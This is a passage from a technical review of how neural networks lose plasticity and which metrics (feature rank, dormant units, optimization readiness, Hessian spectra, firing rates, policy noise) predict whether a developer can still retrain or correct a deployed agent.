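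The theorem covers only the rank metrics. The share of dormant units would have raised an alarm here, because only 98 units are ever active. In a layer of 10,000 units, more than 99% would be dormant.

Wang and colleagues also constructed a classification version, in which every input activates some units but the examples' gradients cancel. Half of the $n$ inputs are labelled 1 and half are labelled 0. Each input activates its own unit and, $2/n$ times as strongly, the units of the inputs with the opposite label. The outgoing weights are again 0, so the network gives every input a probability of ½. If $n=4$, an input labelled 1 pushes the outgoing weight of its own unit up, and the two inputs labelled 0 each push it down half as much. The pushes cancel for every unit, so the full gradient is zero. For $n=100$, the effective rank is about 98.6.

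This version supports a narrower claim, because Wang and colleagues proved zero gain only for training that uses the whole dataset at every step. The gradients of the individual examples are not zero, and they often won't cancel out in a small random batch, so ordinary training might get the network unstuck.

Both networks have every outgoing weight at exactly zero, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Wang and colleagues built them to show that a high rank does not guarantee progress. Experiments are needed to measure how often networks with high rank fail to progress in practice.

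### Why a correction depends on its labels

A correction is a task with particular labels, and whether the stuck network can learn a task depends on the labels. If its weights and inputs stay the same but the labels change to +1 for input 1, −1 for input 2 and 0 for the rest, one step with a learning rate of 400 fits them exactly. The weight norm, the ranks and the dormant fraction are identical for both tasks, so good values of these metrics cannot guarantee that a network will learn a particular correction.

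Choosing carefully which inputs to measure rank on helps with only one of the two constructions. The stuck regression network has no active features on inputs 99 and 100, so a developer who measured rank on just the inputs it gets wrong would find a rank of 0. In the classification version, the network is equally unsure about every input, and the rank is high on the full set that needs correcting.

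Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, give a more general account. For a small learning rate, one step changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,g^\top K g$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of change across the outputs, and each eigenvalue is the speed at which training can produce that pattern. If a correction needs only patterns with an eigenvalue of zero, the first step achieves nothing. Rank counts the patterns that are available, but a developer also needs to know whether they include the ones the correction calls for.

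The kernel's smallest eigenvalue does not depend on the labels. If it is well above zero, the first training step on a fixed set of inputs is guaranteed to allow some progress, whatever the labels are. But Rosseau and colleagues point out that the kernel's rank cannot exceed the number of weights, so a large enough dataset always puts some patterns out of reach. They conclude that no sufficient condition for plasticity exists without an assumption about future tasks. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues derive rank conditions for successful training, though for a linearised ReLU network.

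Real tasks rarely come close to the worst case. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) found that true labels lay mostly along the kernel's strong patterns, while random labels were spread almost evenly. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the squared share of the labels along a pattern was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, except for the few strongest patterns. A pattern that trains ten times more slowly has about a hundredth of the squared share.

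Marreddy and Liu attribute this to similar inputs usually having similar labels. For two nearly identical inputs, the slow pattern raises the output on one and lowers it on the other, and fitting labels that agree doesn't require it. Corrections that have to separate similar requests may rely on slow patterns more than ordinary tasks do, so the explanation is less reassuring for them.

Some tasks are hard even for a fresh network. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) proves that noisy gradient descent on a randomly initialised, fully connected network cannot learn certain true-or-false functions in a reasonable number of steps, because the starting network has no noticeable correlation with them. A correction may therefore be slow because the task is hard, rather than because the agent has lost anything.

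### Averages over many tasks

A developer who doesn't yet know what will need correcting might measure how well the network learns on average across possible tasks. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) defines plasticity this way, by the average loss a network reaches over tasks drawn from some distribution. But a good average can hide a failure on the one task that matters. For example, in the stuck network with 100 inputs, a random set of labels lies, on average, 98% within the patterns that training can produce.

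*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) proposes a label-free metric of this kind that does have a supporting proof. To compute it, a program generates synthetic images, draws a label for each from the network's own predictions, and averages the squared size of the resulting gradients. Cheng proves that this average, multiplied by a small step size, is approximately a lower bound on local redundancy, which is roughly the variety of input-output relationships that the network could reach in one small step.

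Cheng tested the metric on an image classifier with about 5 million weights as it learned thousands of two-class tasks in turn. With the general downward trend removed, the metric had a correlation of 0.09 with accuracy on the next ten tasks, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for two older metrics, weight norm and the share of dormant units. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Some of the rest is noise, because some pairs of classes are much harder to tell apart than others.

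In a second test, Cheng used the metric to choose which checkpoint of a forecasting model to train further on new data. The chosen checkpoints ended with an average error of 0.1937, against 0.1952 for those with the lowest validation loss. Choosing checkpoints by briefly training a new output layer on labelled target data gave a lower average error of 0.1918. The differences are small, but they suggest that testing checkpoints on the actual task is a better way to choose them.

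A bad reading on a label-agnostic metric can be more informative than a good one. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved that two kinds of damage persist whatever the labels. If a unit's activation function is flat on every input, its incoming weights never change. If several units are exact clones, with the same outputs and the same error signals, gradient descent keeps them clones. Either way, the network trains as if it were smaller, but it may still be large enough to learn the correction. In the paper's experiments on simple networks, a little random noise in the gradient also began to separate the clones.

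### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues propose a metric that starts from the gradient on the task itself. Gradient strength is the squared size of the gradient relative to the loss, and gradient reliability is the share of a typical batch's squared gradient that is signal rather than noise:

$$S=\frac{\|g\|^2}{L},\qquad R=\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+V},\qquad \mathrm{OR}=S\,R$$

Here $g$ is the gradient over the whole task with respect to the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $V$ is the variance of the gradient across random batches. Optimization readiness (OR) is the product of strength and reliability. If the loss is 2, the squared gradient is 4 and the variance is 12, then the strength is 2, the reliability is 0.25 and the readiness is 0.5. Readiness is 0 for both of the constructed networks that cannot learn.

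Reliability depends on the batch size because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples in a batch. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) explained this earlier, when describing how noise limits the progress of a single step. Batches four times as large would cut the variance in the example to 3 and raise the reliability to 0.57. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that developers estimate reliability with the batch size they will use for training.

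Their proof that readiness bounds the one-step gain from below takes only a few lines. Assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. A step along a batch gradient $\hat g$ then gives

$$L(\theta_1)\le L(\theta)-\eta\,g\cdot\hat g+\tfrac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|\hat g\|^2$$

The middle term is the progress the slope promises, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. Averaged over random batches, $\hat g$ equals $g$ and $\|\hat g\|^2$ equals $\|g\|^2/R$, so noisier batches make the last term larger. Dividing by the loss, and dropping a factor of ½ to keep the formula simple, gives

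$$\mathcal G^{(1)}\ge\eta S\Big(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{R}\Big)=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta}\,\mathrm{OR},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta\eta}{R}$$

for any learning rate below $R/\beta$. The bound is highest when the learning rate is half that limit. If $\beta$ is 5 in the example, the best learning rate is 0.025, and one step is guaranteed to remove at least 2.5% of the loss on average.

The guarantee covers only one step, after which the gradient may shrink or become noisier. It also requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks don't strictly have because ReLU has a kink at zero. If the learning rate is fixed, higher readiness doesn't always mean a higher bound. A checkpoint with strength 0.6 and reliability 1 has readiness 0.6, more than the 0.5 in the example, but at a learning rate of 0.025 its guaranteed gain is only about 1.3%.

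For language models, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive a different metric that depends on the task. It concerns the readout, the final layer that turns features into a score for each possible token:

$$R_{\mathcal D}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|w^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\right]$$

In this formula, $w$ is the readout's weight matrix and $g$ is the error signal at the output, the difference between the correct token and the predicted probabilities. The ratio measures how strongly the readout passes that signal back to the rest of the network. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the ratio fell on unfamiliar tasks during long training, and learning on those tasks slowed. However, the ratio leaves out learning in the readout. Wang and colleagues' stuck network and their random network both have outgoing weights of 0, so the ratio is 0 for both, although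 the random network can fit its labels in one step.

Gradient-based metrics can detect differences that tests of an agent's answers would miss. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) divided the incoming weights of a quarter of a small network's hidden units by 8 and multiplied their outgoing weights by 8. This left the network's outputs unchanged but altered how it responded to further training on new tasks. They also compared predictions of future learning based on the current checkpoint alone with predictions that added a record of past training. They found no improvement from adding the record, but they held out only six training runs for testing, so they could have detected only a large one.

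### The ranking test

Wang and colleagues then tested how well the metrics rank real checkpoints by trainability, using two standard problems that cause loss of plasticity. In slowly changing regression, a network predicts a number from a string of bits, and one of the slow-moving bits flips after every 1,000 examples. In permuted MNIST, a network classifies handwritten digits whose pixels are rearranged differently for each task. The regression network had two hidden layers of 5 units, and the digit classifier had three layers of 100. They trained each network on 20 sequences, with 1,000 tasks per sequence for regression and 800 for digits, and saved a checkpoint every five tasks.

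They measured the true gain by training each checkpoint on held-out tasks for 1, 10 or 100 steps, with batches of four examples and a learning rate of 0.001, and averaging over 128 repeats. They scored each metric by the share of checkpoint pairs it ranked correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Metric | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
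|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Effective rank of features | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| 99% energy rank of features | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 99% energy rank of tangent kernel | 0.765 | 0.779 | not measured | not measured |
| 99% energy rank of Hessian | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

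Readiness came first in every column, but its lead over effective rank was much smaller on the digits than on the regression problem. The share of active units did worse than chance on the digits, where the checkpoint with more active units was not the more trainable one in most pairs. An alarm based on dormant units would therefore often have picked out the wrong checkpoint.

The scoring rule exaggerates some of the gaps because it counts a tie between two checkpoints as an error, and a metric that can take only a few values produces many ties. In the regression network, the energy rank of a five-unit layer can only be a whole number up to 5, and the share of active units among ten can take only eleven values. Effective rank varies continuously, so ties cannot explain its score of about 0.70.

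The near-perfect one-step scores are also less impressive than they look. With a small learning rate, the one-step gain is approximately the learning rate times the gradient strength, so readiness already includes most of what it is meant to predict. The 100-step scores are better evidence because the theorem doesn't cover that many steps, although 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 is still very little training. Wang and colleagues also measured the gain on the same examples they trained on, so the test doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to new ones.

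To test the metrics on unfamiliar data, Wang and colleagues measured the one-step gain of the digit-trained checkpoints on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, again with rearranged pixels. Readiness ordered 97.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 88.9% for effective rank and 53.4% for the share of active units. Gradient strength alone scored 96.9%, and the plain squared gradient 96.5%. The advantage evidently comes from using the gradient on the actual task, and the exact formula matters little.

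On the easier problem, the regression test, readiness was still the most accurate metric when Wang and colleagues estimated it from only 10 examples. On the digits, its accuracy dropped when they used only 1,000 or 100 examples, and sometimes fell below that of effective rank measured on all 10,000. Some digit checkpoints had high readiness but almost no gain. For a developer these are the most dangerous errors, because they would make an agent look correctable when it isn't.

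The k-step gains rose quickly early in training, perhaps because the first tasks helped the network with similar ones, and declined later. A developer who compared an agent only with a fresh network could therefore miss much of the decline from the agent's peak.

### Corrections that use rewards

All of these tests used supervised tasks, with a right answer for every example. When developers correct an agent with rewards instead, the gradient can vanish for a reason unrelated to plasticity. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's answers to it earn nearly the same reward. An agent that almost always complies with a harmful request earns nearly the same reward every time, so that prompt contributes almost nothing to training. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve this because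 it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with more varied rewards still dominate.

A readiness score computed from the reward gradient would therefore be low even for a perfectly plastic network. To check whether a low score reflects lost plasticity, a developer could also compute readiness on written examples of the refusals they want.

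## Experiments on small networks and reinforcement-learning agents

Both problems in Wang and colleagues' ranking test come from Dohare and colleagues, whose long experiments gave strong evidence of loss of plasticity. An earlier hint came in the early 2000s, when psychologists trained small networks on one set of examples and then added more. After equal amounts of training, the networks had larger errors on the added examples than on the original ones. But these networks were shallow and used older training methods, so the result didn't show whether modern networks behave the same way.

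### Two thousand tasks in a row

Dohare and colleagues built their main test from 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 700 images per class. Each task was to tell two classes apart. They trained a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers for 250 passes through 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others and moved on to the next pair. Between tasks, they set the weights leading into the two output units to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

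With small learning rates, accuracy rose for a while before it fell. The network trained with a learning rate of 0.01 did best on the first two tasks but eventually did worse than a linear network. An agent that is still getting better at new tasks may therefore lose plasticity later.

Dohare and colleagues examined the inside of the network on problems that needed less compute, including a sequence of 800 permuted-digit tasks with one pass through 60,000 images each. As accuracy fell, the share of dead units and the size of the weights grew, and the effective rank of the features shrank. Each of these trends was a possible explanation for the decline and a possible warning sign. The evidence for any one of them was weak, though, because quantities that all drift during a long training run will correlate whether or not one causes another.

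### Counterexamples

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* found that such correlations did not hold across learning problems. In a set of small reinforcement-learning problems, weight norm correlated positively with plasticity for some kinds of observation and negatively for others. The sign of the correlation between feature rank and plasticity depended on how the problem assigned rewards.

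Lewandowski and colleagues looked for counterexamples in a more controlled experiment. They took 1,280 images of handwritten digits, shuffled the labels at regular intervals and gave the network 200 passes to learn each new labelling. Every labelling is equally hard for a fresh network, so if the error at the end of each task keeps rising, the cause must lie in the network. They varied only the activation function, testing ReLU, tanh, leaky ReLU (which lets a small fraction of each negative value through) and the identity function (which returns its input unchanged).

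The ReLU and leaky-ReLU networks learned the first few labellings well and then deteriorated, until their error was higher than that of the identity network, which cannot learn features at all. The tanh and identity networks kept their error low throughout. A metric that explains loss of plasticity should therefore worsen in the two networks that deteriorated and hold steady in the other two, and none of the metrics that Lewandowski and colleagues checked did so:

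- **Dormancy.** A leaky-ReLU unit always has some slope, so it cannot block the gradient as a dead ReLU unit does. The leaky-ReLU network lost plasticity anyway.
- **Feature rank.** The rank fell in the tanh network, which kept its plasticity.
- **Weight norm.** The trend in the norm disagreed with the trend in the error for at least one activation function.
- **Update size.** Shrinking updates seem an obvious sign of a network that has stopped learning, but in the leaky-ReLU network the updates grew.

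Lewandowski and colleagues also trained a leaky-ReLU network with a penalty that kept its feature rank high. Both its feature rank and its error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

These results show that none of these metrics explains every case. But a metric that fails across activation functions could still track the decline of a single ReLU network, which may be enough for a developer who watches one agent and doesn't change its activation function halfway through. The results also don't make tanh a safe choice, since the tanh network lost plasticity when Lewandowski and colleagues used the full set of digits.

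### Curvature at the start of a new task

The identity network kept its plasticity even though it has several layers and its training is far from simple. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that the curvature from non-linear activation functions must matter. They proposed that a network loses plasticity when its loss curves in fewer and fewer directions at the start of a new task. In their experiments on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, the rank of the Hessian at the start of a task fell as plasticity declined.

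Prakash and colleagues worked out how many such directions a network needs. They analysed a ReLU network whose units stay fixed in their on or off state, so that its output is linear in the weights being trained. The error on a task then splits into components along the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel, and each step of gradient descent multiplies a component by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. After $K$ steps, the fraction left is $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$. For this fraction to be no more than $\gamma$, the eigenvalue must be at least

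$$\epsilon=\frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta}\approx\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta K}$$

The number of eigenvalues above this threshold is the network's ε-rank. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the threshold is about 0.069, and any component with a smaller eigenvalue will keep more than half of its error. If the loss is half the squared error and must end at or below 0.005, the final error can be at most $\sqrt{2\times0.005}=0.1$. Training will therefore miss the loss target if these slow components start with a combined error above 0.2.

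This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because correction also depends on whether the error falls on the fast components, as with the kernel's plain rank. The threshold depends on the training budget. Ten times as many steps would lower it to about 0.007, so a network that can't be corrected in a short training run might be correctable in a longer one.

Prakash and colleagues also proved that, in an infinitely wide version of this network, rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the tangent kernel unchanged. One permuted-digit task is therefore no harder than another for a fresh network, so the deterioration must come from earlier training.

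Prakash and colleagues measured the spectrum of the Hessian, the full distribution of its eigenvalues, at the start of each task in ordinary networks. On the ImageNet pairs, the spectrum had many positive eigenvalues at task 50, but by task 300 most had shrunk to near zero and only a few isolated ones remained, which they call spectral collapse. On both the ImageNet pairs and the permuted digits, a higher ε-rank of the Hessian at the start of a task was associated with higher accuracy at the end. The spectrum was also fairly sensitive, since a network that lost only about 1% of its accuracy had a visibly narrower range of eigenvalues than networks that lost none.

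The collapse preceded the failure to learn, which makes this one of the few results about timing. But the spectrum was measured at the start of a task and accuracy at the end of the same task, so at best a developer would see the collapse just before training on that task. The link is also only a statistical association, and a network could fail to learn without a collapse beforehand.

The relationship between Hessian rank and performance was weaker on incremental CIFAR, where a network learns to classify photographs from 5 classes, then 10, and so on up to 100. Prakash and colleagues found no clear link across all 20 tasks, but they did find one across the first ten. They give two reasons. First, the tasks get harder, so accuracy falls even in a network that has lost none of its ability to learn. They therefore compared each network with a fresh one. Second, the share of classes that are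 new shrinks from half at the second task to one in twenty at the last, and a network that has already fitted nearly all the data has a low Hessian rank for that reason alone.

Corrective examples could cause the same confusion. If a developer mixes a few hundred examples of refusals into a large set of tasks the agent already does well, the Hessian rank on the mixture may be low even though the agent can learn the refusals. Measuring the rank on the refusals alone would avoid the problem.

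The number of dead units was misleading on this test too, because it fell as training went on. Each new task brought more classes, so each unit was more likely to respond to at least one image. Prakash and colleagues compared the count with that of a network reset at every task. A developer could make the same comparison for an agent whose daily work is becoming more varied.

### When training fails despite a high Hessian rank

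Lewandowski later helped to find counterexamples to the curvature account. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) trained small networks with the Adam optimiser on 40 tasks, each a new random labelling of handwritten digits. One network used weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Its Hessian rank stayed high while its accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits. Another network, trained with a penalty that keeps the distribution of weights close to its starting distribution, had a similar Hessian rank, but its accuracy held at about 65%.

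In other pairs of networks, other metrics failed to distinguish the network that lost trainability from the one that kept it. Sharpness and weight norm rose in two leaky-ReLU networks with different slopes for negative inputs, but only one lost trainability catastrophically. The gradient norm fell in a network that lost trainability and fell even faster in one that kept it.

Baveja and colleagues argue that training can fail because its steps are too long for the conditions, and they derive two limits on the step size. The first comes from noise in the gradient. A step is guaranteed to lower the loss on average if its size $\alpha$ satisfies

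$$\alpha<\frac{2R}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the largest curvature along the update, and $R$ is the gradient reliability from Wang and colleagues' optimization readiness. Suppose $L$ is 5, the squared gradient is 4 and the variance across batches is 12, so that $R$ is 0.25. The limit is then 0.1, so a step size of 0.05 is small enough. If only the squared gradient changes, falling to 1, the limit drops to about 0.03, and the same step size can raise the loss on average. The curvature is the same in both cases, so Hessian rank and sharpness would not detect the problem.

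The second limit comes from curvature that changes from step to step. In a single direction with a constant curvature of 10 and a step size of 0.15, each step multiplies the error by $1-0.15\times10=-0.5$, so the error halves in size. If the curvature instead alternates between 1 and 19, its average is still 10, but two successive steps multiply the error by $0.85\times(-1.85)\approx-1.57$, so the error grows. Baveja and colleagues measure this instability as volatility, the variance of the sharpness divided by its mean, after adjusting the sharpness for the way Adam scales its steps. The second limit is inversely proportional to the volatility, which is 0 in the steady case and 8.1 in the alternating one.

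In the network with weight decay, volatility rose before accuracy fell. A limit that combined noise and volatility predicted drops in accuracy better than either alone. The results on timing are promising, but they come from one small network architecture and one kind of task, and they don't show how often volatility rises without a later failure.

The problem was also concentrated in the first layer, where steps often exceeded the combined limit while those in the second and third layers stayed below it. Figures for the whole network mostly followed the first layer and hid the fact that the other two were healthier.

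Baveja and colleagues then used the combined limit to adjust each layer's learning rate during training. With this control, the weight-decay network kept improving from task to task instead of falling to chance. If an agent fails a correction for this reason, a developer may be able to fix it with a lower learning rate or larger batches, without directly changing the weights. Some of the failures may have come from a learning rate that was wrong from the start rather than from loss of plasticity. When the networks used concatenated ReLU, which passes on the positive and negative parts of each sum separately, accuracy stayed near chance even in runs with a reset at every task.

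### Firing rates and the older metrics

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, compared training methods by each ReLU unit's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. A unit that is never active contributes nothing, while one that is always active still passes gradients but acts as a linear function, so the network loses a nonlinearity it could use to separate inputs. Robine and colleagues argue that a unit helps most to distinguish inputs when it is active on about half of them.

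On the ImageNet pairs, ordinary training ended at 79.0% accuracy, and most units had firing rates near zero. A network with batch normalisation and weight decay ended at 88.8%, with more balanced firing rates. On incremental CIFAR, ordinary training reached 74.4%, compared with 76.6% for a network restarted from scratch for each task. ReDo, which resets dormant units, did worse than both, at 72.7%.

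Robine and colleagues measured older metrics on five runs of each method, so we can check which of those metrics would have identified the worst performers.

| Metric | ImageNet pairs | Incremental CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dormant units | highest for the least accurate method | highest for the three least accurate methods, in the right order |
| Effective rank | by far the lowest for the least accurate method | no reliable order |
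| Spectral norm | no consistent order | highest for the two least accurate methods |
| Average weight size | separated networks with batch normalisation from those without | smallest for the two least accurate methods |

The spectral norm is the most that a layer's weights can stretch an input, and Robine and colleagues took the largest value across layers.

Dormancy did rather well as a metric in this comparison. On incremental CIFAR, 62% of units ended up dormant with ReDo, 50% with ordinary training and about 20% with a method that shrinks the weights and adds noise. No other method had more than 5%. Dormancy distinguished the failures but could not be used to rank the methods that worked, which might be good enough for an alarm. This seems at odds with Wang and colleagues' ranking test, where the share of active units did worse than chance on the digits. One possible reason is that their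 test compared many checkpoints from the same training method, which differed less than the methods Robine and colleagues compared.

On incremental CIFAR, the networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weights, and across eight methods the rank correlation between the two was −0.95. Robine and colleagues explain that dormant units receive no gradient, so nothing opposes the weight decay that shrinks their weights. An alarm triggered by growing weights would therefore have missed the networks with the most dormant units. On the ImageNet pairs, effective rank ended at 92 for ordinary training and between 257 and 333 for the variants with batch normalisation and weight decay. On CIFAR, however, most of the differences in effective rank between methods were smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

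Robine and colleagues conclude that firing rates are the better diagnostic because they were informative on both benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours firing rates, because a person reads their whole distribution from a chart, while the other metrics each give a single number for ranking the methods. It is also unclear what a healthy distribution looks like. The most accurate network on the ImageNet pairs, at 91.2%, had firing rates spread from 0 to 100%, and pushing them all to 50% lowered its accuracy by about half a point. The charts show firing rates and accuracy changing together, which is weaker evidence that firing rates could serve as a warning than if they had changed before accuracy did.

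The later layers of the ImageNet network collapsed while the first two stayed active, but in Baveja and colleagues' experiments the first layer went wrong. A developer therefore cannot choose one layer in advance to watch.

### Policy noise in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because an agent's actions determine what data it learns from. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. For each situation, the network outputs an average action $\mu$, and the agent draws its action $a$ from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. This randomness lets the agent try new actions, and it usually decreases during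 training.

Shrinking $\sigma$ changes the gradient and the curvature even if the network stays the same. For a single action, the part of the log-probability that depends on $\mu$ is

$$\log\pi(a)=-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\dots,\qquad \frac{\partial\log\pi(a)}{\partial\mu}=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The distance $a-\mu$ is typically about as large as $\sigma$, so the gradient grows like $1/\sigma$ and the sharpness like $1/\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore cuts the largest stable learning rate to a quarter. Grieco and colleagues proved versions of these results for PPO. They also trained a simulated robot arm, resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations, and measured exponents slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the sharpness.

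They also proved that, as $\sigma$ approaches zero, the effective rank of the Hessian falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the number of examples in a batch. This bound can be loose. In the robot-arm runs, which had seven joints and 24,576 examples per batch, it is about 172,000, which may exceed the number of weights in a small control network.

The next experiment used a simulated four-legged robot whose friction with the ground changed every 2 million steps. Across 100 runs per method, rewards collapsed where $\sigma$ collapsed, and the methods that prevented a collapse in reward also kept $\sigma$ larger. Grieco and colleagues then made $\sigma$ in ordinary PPO agents follow the course it had taken in agents with weight decay, and the PPO agents did about as well as those with weight decay. Reducing the learning rate in line with $\sigma^2$ avoided the collapse but left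 rewards slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for other methods. Sharpness therefore seems to account for the collapse but not for the agent's failure to adapt to new ground.

In a more direct demonstration, Grieco and colleagues locked one of the trained robot arm's joints and continued training for 500 iterations. Agents that started this phase with $\sigma$ reset to 1 solved the altered task within 100 iterations, well ahead of agents that kept a small $\sigma$, even those that received a bonus for varied actions. Evidently, the pretrained networks could learn the new task but had lacked varied actions to learn from. A developer who saw high sharpness and slow learning in an agent like this might wrongly conclude that its network had lost plasticity.

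### Noisy environments and the search for an early sign

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured trainability directly. They trained agents with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and critic networks estimate the total reward that will follow. The agents controlled three simulated bodies while random noise disturbed their observations or actions. At intervals, Bordne and Biedenkapp created artificial targets by adding random offsets to a critic's predictions, then measured the critic's k-step gain on these targets. Because each target is the current prediction plus an offset, the starting loss is about the same at every checkpoint, which makes the gains easier to compare.

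How well this measure matched performance depended on the task. When the agents had to make a four-legged body run, most of those that did no better than random had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity, and more noise in the observations produced more such agents. With a humanoid body the link was weaker, and agents with only a mild loss often failed when the noise was high. With a simple two-legged walker, final performance had a slight negative correlation with plasticity. So even a direct test of trainability did not reliably predict how well an agent would perform its task, at least when the test used arbitrary targets.

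Plasticity fell most early in training. This drop might be an early warning, but the comparison with performance used each agent's average plasticity over the whole run and its final score, so it cannot show which declined first. In the worst case, the four-legged body with heavy observation noise, the critic's estimates of future reward also grew out of control. Bordne and Biedenkapp regard this instability as the main cause of failure in the hardest settings. It is easy to monitor and needs a different remedy from a gradual loss of plasticity.

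An agent with a low reading can also perform well. Robine and colleagues trained a standard agent on the Atari game *DemonAttack* and found that almost all its units had very low firing rates. The agent still scored about 50 times as high as a human, on a scale where random play scores 0, and about as high as a version with layer normalisation. Balancing the firing rates raised the score by about a tenth. These experiments do not show whether the network with low firing rates would have struggled to learn something new, which matters more to a developer who wants to correct an agent.

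### How closely these tasks resemble a correction

Shuffled labels are the closest of these tasks to a correction, because the network has to replace answers it has already learned for familiar inputs. But the labels are random, so the network must memorise them one by one, whereas a developer who trains an agent to refuse certain requests wants it to refuse similar ones it has never seen. The ImageNet pairs test the network on new images, but each pair has new classes, so the network has no old answers to replace. Permuted digits and changes in friction also require an agent to adapt to new conditions rather than abandon a habit.

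Most of these studies record error, accuracy or reward after a fixed amount of training on the new task, without checking again later, so they don't show whether a correction would last once daily learning resumes.

Most of the results are associations, either over time in one network or across networks trained in different ways. Comparisons across training methods are especially hard to apply to a deployed agent, because a method such as batch normalisation can change a metric and plasticity independently. The findings on timing are the most useful for a warning. A collapsed Hessian spectrum came before a failure to learn the current task, and volatile sharpness came before a fall in accuracy, but both results come from small networks learning ordinary tasks.

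## Experiments that change an internal quantity and then train again

To test whether something makes learning harder, researchers can change only that thing, then train the altered network and an unaltered one on the same task. If the two learn differently, the change must be responsible. Watching a quantity drift cannot show this. Grieco and colleagues ran such a test with their robot arm when they reset only the policy noise.

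Researchers can often change only a training setting, which shifts several internal quantities at once. The experiment then shows that the setting matters, but not which quantity causes the effect. When researchers can change a quantity directly, they may push it far beyond the values it reaches in ordinary training, so the results may not apply there.

### Heavier weight decay before fine-tuning

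In AdamW, a common variant of Adam, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly after each gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\gamma_t\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta'_t$ is the weights after the gradient step, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 17,000 steps at the usual decay strength of 0.1, and in about 1,700 steps at a strength of 1.0.

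Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained language models that differed only in the strength of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The models came from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families and had between 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. Four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per weight, and a fifth group trained on 140.

On the six reasoning tasks, the best strength was 1.0 in all four groups with 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 in the group with 140. In four of the five groups, a strength lower than this gave the best pretraining loss. The contrast was clearest in the group with 140 tokens per weight, where strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would have picked the one with strength 0.1, which did noticeably worse than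 the other two after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning learning rate may simply have suited the models pretrained with heavier weight decay, since their weights are smaller and a step of a given length changes them by a larger share. To test this, Han and colleagues produced 216 more fine-tuned models, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning. Heavier decay in pretraining still gave better results when they compared each pretrained model at its own best settings. This makes the learning-rate explanation unlikely, but doesn't rule it out, because the learning rates spanned only a factor of six.

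This study measures plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which can be higher partly because a model started closer to the goal. Simple linear classifiers identified the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the features of models with heavier decay, and Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have had less left to learn. A developer may not care why the final score is better, but the result is weaker evidence that the networks had become better at learning.

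One of the twelve tasks resembles a correction. Han and colleagues mixed between 300 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, fine-tuned the models on the mixture and scored their replies to 100 harmful prompts. They report that heavier decay helped on this task too. The models were freshly pretrained and had no earlier safety training or trained-in bad habit, so the task was closer to a first round of safety training than to a correction.

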